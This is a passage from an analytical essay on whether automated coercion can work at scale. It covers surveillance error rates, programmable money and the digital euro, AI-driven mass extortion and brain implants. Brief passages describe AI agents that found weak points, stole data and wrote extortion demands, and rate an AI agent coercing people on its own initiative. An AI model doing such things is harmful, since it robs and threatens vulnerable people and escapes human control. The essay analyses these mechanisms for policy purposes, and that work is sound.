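|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes, though perhaps not that an AI is talking | Yes | Low with AI, high with skilled people | Strong for opinions and small gifts, but the effect fades | Easy, but persuasion is usually lawful |
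| Manipulation | Usually not | Yes, if she realises what is happening | Low for whoever controls the chatbot | Strong for one low-stakes choice | Hard without the operator's instructions |
| Personalised nudging | Sometimes | Yes, easily | Low per person, after collecting the data | Mixed | Hard |
| Obstructive design | Yes | Yes, with patience | Low until a regulator acts | Suggestive, mainly from enforcement | Fairly easy |
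| Built-in limits | Usually, on reaching the limit | Only by getting round the device | Mostly the cost of design and installation | Strong for blocking the act itself | Easy to show, though the operator may have a right to impose it |
| Coercion | Yes, or it fails | Yes, at a price | Low for the threat, sometimes high for the punishment | Strong for lockout on agreed loans, weaker elsewhere | Easy if the message survives and someone can find the sender |

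## Could automated coercion work on a large scale without force behind it?

The Ugandan solar lock worked on customers who had signed a contract, understood the penalty and could see the light come back on after they paid. A scheme aimed at a whole population would have to work on people who had not agreed to it. It would also wrongly accuse many people, and its targets could talk to each other and refuse together.

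### Ten million people under watch

Suppose a government uses software to monitor 10 million people, and 1% of them break a rule. The software flags 95% of the people who break it and 1% of everyone else. It flags 95,000 of the 100,000 people who broke the rule and 99,000 of the 9.9 million who obeyed it. Just over half of the people flagged are innocent, even though the software classifies about 99% of people correctly.

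These mistakes hardly weaken the threat. If every accusation brings the penalty, breaking the rule carries a 95% chance of punishment and obeying it a 1% chance, so the gap between p and q in the compliance formula is 0.94. A citizen who thinks only of the penalty should obey. The harm falls on the 99,000 people who did nothing wrong, and a government that cared about them could hear every accusation before punishing anyone. At half an hour each, the hearings would take 97,000 hours, a year's work for about 57 officials.

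If the software checks everyone once a week and its errors fall at random, about 41% of those who never break the rule will be falsely accused at least once within a year. The gap over the whole year then shrinks to 0.59 at most, and hearing every case takes nearly 3,000 officials. If errors instead fall repeatedly on the same people, for example because a camera misreads certain faces, fewer people are falsely accused, but those who are gain almost nothing by obeying.

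The accusations also become less reliable as the threat succeeds. If fear makes nine in ten of the rule-breakers obey, 10,000 remain. The software then flags 9,500 of them and 99,900 innocent people, more than ten wrong accusations for every right one. A second test with a 1% error rate would cut the 99,000 false accusations to 990, but only if it made different mistakes from the first. A second program looking at the same blurred photograph would probably make the same mistakes.

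### When many people refuse together

Now suppose that each punishment takes up an official's time, so the government can punish only 100,000 people a year. When 1% of people break the rule, the software flags 194,000 people and officials can punish about half of them. A rule-breaker's risk of punishment is about 49%. When 30% break the rule, the software flags 2.92 million people, and the risk falls to about 3%. Each additional rule-breaker slightly lowers the risk for the others. This may partly explain why more and more women in Tehran went out with their hair uncovered even though the cameras stayed up.

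Refusing in large numbers protects people much less when no official is needed to impose the penalty, because a program that can block one person's payments can block three million people's. Mass refusal then has to hurt the operator some other way. If three million people cannot pay, shopkeepers lose customers and have a reason to complain or accept another form of payment. A delivery platform that suspended a third of its couriers would struggle to deliver its orders.

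The hard part of mass refusal is getting enough people to start. The first to refuse suffer the full penalty, and an automated system can impose it within seconds, before anyone else has joined them.

### Money with rules built in

Programmable money could be used to punish people this way. *Digital Euro* (2026) describes it as digital money for a predefined purpose, like a voucher, with limits on where, when or with whom the holder can use it. It differs from a conditional payment, such as one that leaves a buyer's account only when the parcel arrives.

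*Classifying Tokenised Money* (2025) sorts digital money partly by what the issuer can do to it. The issuer of USDC, a privately issued digital dollar, can freeze or seize a holder's tokens and blacklist an account. China's central bank can set expiry dates, spending limits and approved uses for its digital currency, the e-CNY. Nobody can do this with DAI, another dollar-linked token, which follows only the rules of its own program. So the technology for restricting money by person and by purpose already exists. *A Risk Mitigation Model of Monetary Ecosystem with Stablecoins* (2025) reports that the e-CNY also allows people to pay each other offline.

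Whether such a restriction is coercive depends on the baseline of what people already had or were entitled to. A government that hands out shopping vouchers with an expiry date is making an offer, since nobody was entitled to them. But if it puts an expiry date on wages, it takes away something people already had. If it then offers to lift the date for those who stay away from demonstrations, it is coercing them.

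The European Union has gone furthest in setting written limits on its digital money. The European Central Bank (ECB) has said that the digital euro would "never be programmable money", though it could support conditional payments, and the European Commission's proposed law takes the same position. *Digital Euro* calls it strange to say "never" about a technology that people can easily modify when political demands change. It also notes that some restrictions might be useful, such as age checks that protect the buyer's privacy, and that Singapore's monetary authority takes a different view of programmable money.

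The objection is sound as far as the software goes. Nobody can verify today that the ECB will keep its promise to leave a capability unused in ten years, just as nobody can verify that a blackmailer will keep a promise to delete a photograph. A legal ban is stronger than a promise because lawmakers would have to repeal it in public. But the law is not finished. EU governments agreed on their position in December 2025, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Digitaler Euro* (2026), and the European Parliament later voted by 416 to 169, with 22 abstentions, to start negotiating with them. According to Europe Sun's *European Parliament committee approves digital euro legislation*, the institutions hoped to adopt the law by the end of 2026, and the ECB wants to introduce the currency by 2029.

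The European Parliament's position on the digital euro, set out in 24 Chasa's *ЕП подкрепи откриването на преговорите със Съвета по предложението за цифрово евро* (2026), would weaken several conditions that coercion needs. The system would check transactions without revealing personal data, which would limit observation. Each person could hold only a limited amount of digital euros, so most people's savings would stay elsewhere. Above all, euro countries would have to maintain access to cash, and businesses could not refuse it. Fernando Navarrete, Parliament's lead negotiator, said the aim was "to offer more options and preserve freedom of choice", according to PYMNTS's *EU Lawmakers OK Talks on Digital Euro Framework* (2026).

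Cash weakens the threat of a blocked wallet, as a kerosene lamp weakens the threat of the solar lock. If a wallet holds €2,000 but its owner can get by on banknotes with €50 worth of extra trips and bother, the threat to block it is worth about €50. A friend can also buy a train ticket for someone barred from buying one, and people with restricted vouchers can sell them at a discount. However, cash protects people only while shops and banks still handle it. In Britain it fell from 63% of payments in 2006 to 28% in 2018.

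If people stopped believing the ECB's promise, they would probably hold as few digital euros as possible, and control over the currency would lose its coercive power before anyone made a threat. They might move to something no better, such as stablecoins, which are private tokens that track an ordinary currency. Ryan Rugg, an executive at Citi, says that stablecoins "have kind of taken over the narrative", according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Gives Digital Euro Its Blessing* (2026). Someone who leaves the digital euro for USDC, a stablecoin, depends on a company that can freeze the tokens instead of a central bank bound by public law.

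A government can cut off a critic's money without programmable money. Canada froze protesters' accounts through ordinary banks. Programmable money would allow more precise restrictions. Freezing an account can leave a family unable to buy food, which attracts press coverage and angers judges. Blocking 4,000 named people from buying train tickets to the capital for one weekend would look almost trivial. If the block came without warning, it would be a built-in limit on what they could do. It would become coercion once people learned that their ability to buy tickets depended on what they posted online.

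Even then, people could avoid the system by using cash or foreign money. Banning these takes inspectors and police, so the most severe version of the scheme would still depend on force.

### Extortion with almost nobody behind it

A criminal cannot forbid the alternatives, but may not need to control anyone for long. Such a criminal might give an AI agent a stolen database and a budget, then wait for victims to pay. In earlier cases, agents have found weak points, stolen data and written demands. Carrying out the threat can be as easy as making it, because sending a file to the victim's contacts takes no more work than sending the demand.

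An automated operation would still need people to move the money. If victims pay by bank transfer, somebody has to open the accounts. Suppose a bank closes each account after it has received $5,000. An operation that takes $200 from each of 10,000 victims then needs 400 accounts, and police can arrest any of the people who opened them, as India's investigators have started to do. The work of opening accounts grows with the money collected, however cheap the messages become.

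Cryptocurrency removes the need for account holders, but investigators can follow payments on a public ledger, and the issuer of a token such as USDC can freeze it. Some tokens can't be frozen, but most people who want to spend them on rent have to change them into ordinary money first. An agent that needed only computing time could perhaps pay for it directly in tokens, without a human accomplice, though none of the documented cases worked that way.

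Victims would also adapt by paying less as cheap software attracts more bluffers. If 1,000 extortionists hold real secrets and 99,000 are bluffing, a victim who can't tell them apart and faces $10,000 of harm should pay at most $100. Bluffing lowers every extortionist's income, but no single bluffer has a reason to stop.

An extortionist with real material can prove it by attaching a sample, and this is where AI could do the most damage. A program can search thousands of stolen mailboxes for the one message that would end a marriage, a search too laborious for any gang to do by hand. A sample makes the threat credible, but it doesn't assure the victim that paying will end the demands. An automated system that can send another demand next month at no cost probably will, and a victim who expects that has little reason to pay, even if the sample is genuine.

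Blackmail victims rarely refuse together because each of them is hiding something. Mass threats partly remove this obstacle. Once everyone in an office has received the same message, nobody is ashamed to mention it, and people learn from each other that nothing happens to those who ignore it. Software that wrote a different message to each person would make the pattern harder to spot. Targets can also change their numbers or block strangers, and phone and email companies can filter demands before anyone reads them.

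A scheme that most people ignore can still do great harm. If one person in a thousand pays, a campaign against 10 million people has 10,000 victims, who are likely to be the most frightened and isolated. Mass extortion without force looks feasible as a way to rob a vulnerable minority, but much less feasible as a way to govern a population's behaviour, because that would require a threat that people keep believing.

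### Control through the brain

Some writers fear a technology that would not depend on belief. In October 2026 the journal *Torture* published an essay by John Hawkins about "nano-totalitarianism". He argues that brain-computer interfaces developed with defence money, which read signals from the brain or stimulate it, could combine with language models and databases that merge many kinds of personal records. He suggests that this combination might reach into a person's inner life and condition it continuously. He traces the idea back to MKUltra, the illegal CIA programme that searched for a truth serum and ways to manipulate behaviour between 1953 and 1973. According to the journal, he separates what the technology can do now from plausible future combinations and from pure speculation.

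Rafferty (2021) argued that brain-computer interfaces raise the risk of a global totalitarian state, both by monitoring brains and by stimulating them.

Current devices can read far more than they could a decade ago. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (Sankaran and Chiong, 2026) describes a patient with severe vocal paralysis who produced sentences through an implant at an average of 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary speech. Most such systems decode words that the user is trying to say, but *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports decoding words that three people with severe speech impairments only imagined saying. Its researchers also showed that careful training of the decoder could stop private inner speech from leaking out, and had users unlock the system with a keyword. Those protections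 help only while the designers want them, and an interrogator would leave them out.

But the implants work on people who have had brain surgery and who cooperate. Sankaran and Chiong write that the devices on sale that don't need surgery give only a rough indication of states such as fatigue or focus.

Writing to the brain is much cruder than reading from it. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes a study in which researchers stimulated the touch area of five people's brains over 2 to 10 years. The participants felt touch. In 53 cases the sensation outlasted the stimulation, usually by less than ten seconds, and none was painful. Producing a feeling in the hand is very far from producing a wish or a belief. Stimulating other parts of the brain for medical reasons has affected patients' mood and thinking, which is a reason for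 caution, but it has not given doctors control over patients' decisions.

Scale is an even bigger obstacle. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* found only 80 people in the research literature who had used implants of this kind. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has had more than 30 participants. In November 2026 it announced that the US drug regulator had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support a later application to sell a device. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) notes that the implant is still experimental.

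Older implants that ease Parkinson's symptoms by stimulating deep parts of the brain have helped more than 244,000 patients since 1997. Yet only 1% to 2% of eligible American patients have the operation each year, partly because they fear the risks. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the barriers. If so few sick people accept a proven implant that would help them, healthy people will not volunteer for one that controls them. A government would have to operate on them by force, which would make the coercion physical.

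The people most exposed are those who already depend on an implant. One woman in the Netherlands used hers at home for years, and for more than three of those years it was her only way to start a conversation. Whoever maintains such a device could threaten to switch it off, much as a solar company can lock a household's system, but the user would have no substitute like a kerosene lamp. Nobody is known to have made such a threat. A rule against companies switching off working implants over debts or disputes would be easy to adopt now, while there are few devices.

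An interrogator can also coerce with a machine that doesn't work, provided the prisoner believes in it. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* mentions that India's criminal justice system has used lie detection based on brainwaves, and rejects the argument that we need not worry because such methods require the subject's cooperation. Pérez-Sales writes that laboratory accuracy does not carry over reliably to real interrogations, and that false positives have severe consequences. These cases depend on the force of a prison, so they are weak evidence about control at a distance.

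Collective refusal has already stopped one scheme of this kind. In the 1970s the US government funded research into psychosurgery and electrical brain stimulation as ways to control urban unrest. Civil rights groups, including the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union, opposed it before anyone knew whether the method worked. The Congressional Black Caucus took up the cause, and state legislatures later regulated psychosurgery.

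### Fewer providers, cheaper watching

Hawkins's argument largely holds without the implants. Phones, payment records and cameras already reveal a great deal about people, and language models can read it all. Suppose an official needs ten hours a year to go through one person's messages and payments. Watching 10 million people would then take about 59,000 officials. Software that did the same work for $5 a person would cost $50 million, which many governments and some companies could afford.

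Dependence on a few providers makes automated coercion more dangerous because it removes the alternatives that protect people who refuse. If three independent services each have a 10% chance of refusing a customer, the chance that all three refuse is one in a thousand, but it rises to one in ten if they all follow the same list. The digital euro is meant to reduce reliance on American card networks as transatlantic relations worsen, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026), and Parliament has warned that leaving digital payments to private and non-EU providers could exclude people in new ways. A shop, its bank and its customers' phones may also depend on the same cloud company. Someone shut out of identity checks and payments at once has no easy alternative, so the operator doesn't need police to enforce its demands.

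This is the best reason for alarm, and it is possible with existing technology. But the providers would have to act together. They might do so out of caution, as banks do when they all drop a customer who looks risky, but usually a state has ordered them to and can use police to enforce the order.

However, surveillance meets only one of the six conditions. The operator still has to punish people, answer complaints and convince people that obeying will end the penalties. Iran used cameras, an app and a million text messages, but compliance fell in its capital when the government became reluctant to use violence. Ransomware gangs' tools improve every year, but the share of victims who pay has fallen. Operators that rely on the public for taxes, sales or labour also lose when they shut out large numbers of people. These examples are limited evidence, though, because they involve penalties that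 people could avoid or survive, and neither Iranian drivers nor hacked companies lost all their accounts at once.

The ratings below are judgements. "Strong" means that the mechanism meets the condition in most cases, and "weak" that it usually does not.

| Mechanism | Observation | Lever | Credibility | Assurance | Protection of the operator | Low cost per target | Force behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
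| Lockout on an agreed loan | Strong | Partial for a lamp, strong for a car | Strong | Strong if the lender is honest | Strong | Strong | Courts, which lenders seldom need |
| Suspending a courier's account | Strong | Strong | Partial, since the rules are vague | Weak | Strong, but weaker where EU rules apply | Strong | No |
| Encrypting a company's files | Strong | Strong without backups | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | No |
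| Blackmail over stolen data or images | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial | No |
| Ransom through a smart contract (modelled only) | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | Unknown | No |
| Messaging a debtor's contacts | Strong | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial | Strong | No |
| "Digital arrest" | Strong | None, but the target believes in one | Strong until an outsider steps in | Strong, but false | Partial | Weak | No, but the target fears it |
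| Monitoring a partner | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak | Often |
| State lists, texts and tags | Partial | Strong | Depends on the police | Partial | Strong | Strong for warnings, weak for punishment | Yes |
| AI agent acting on its own initiative | Partial | Partial | Weak if the target can switch it off | Weak | Partial | Strong | No |
| Programmable money | Strong, unless privacy rules hold | Weak while people can use cash | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | Yes, to keep people from switching |
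| Mass extortion by AI | Strong | Partial | Weak once threats are common | Weak | Partial | Strong until the money has to move | No |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Weak | Strong for the few who depend on one | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Yes, to implant the unwilling |
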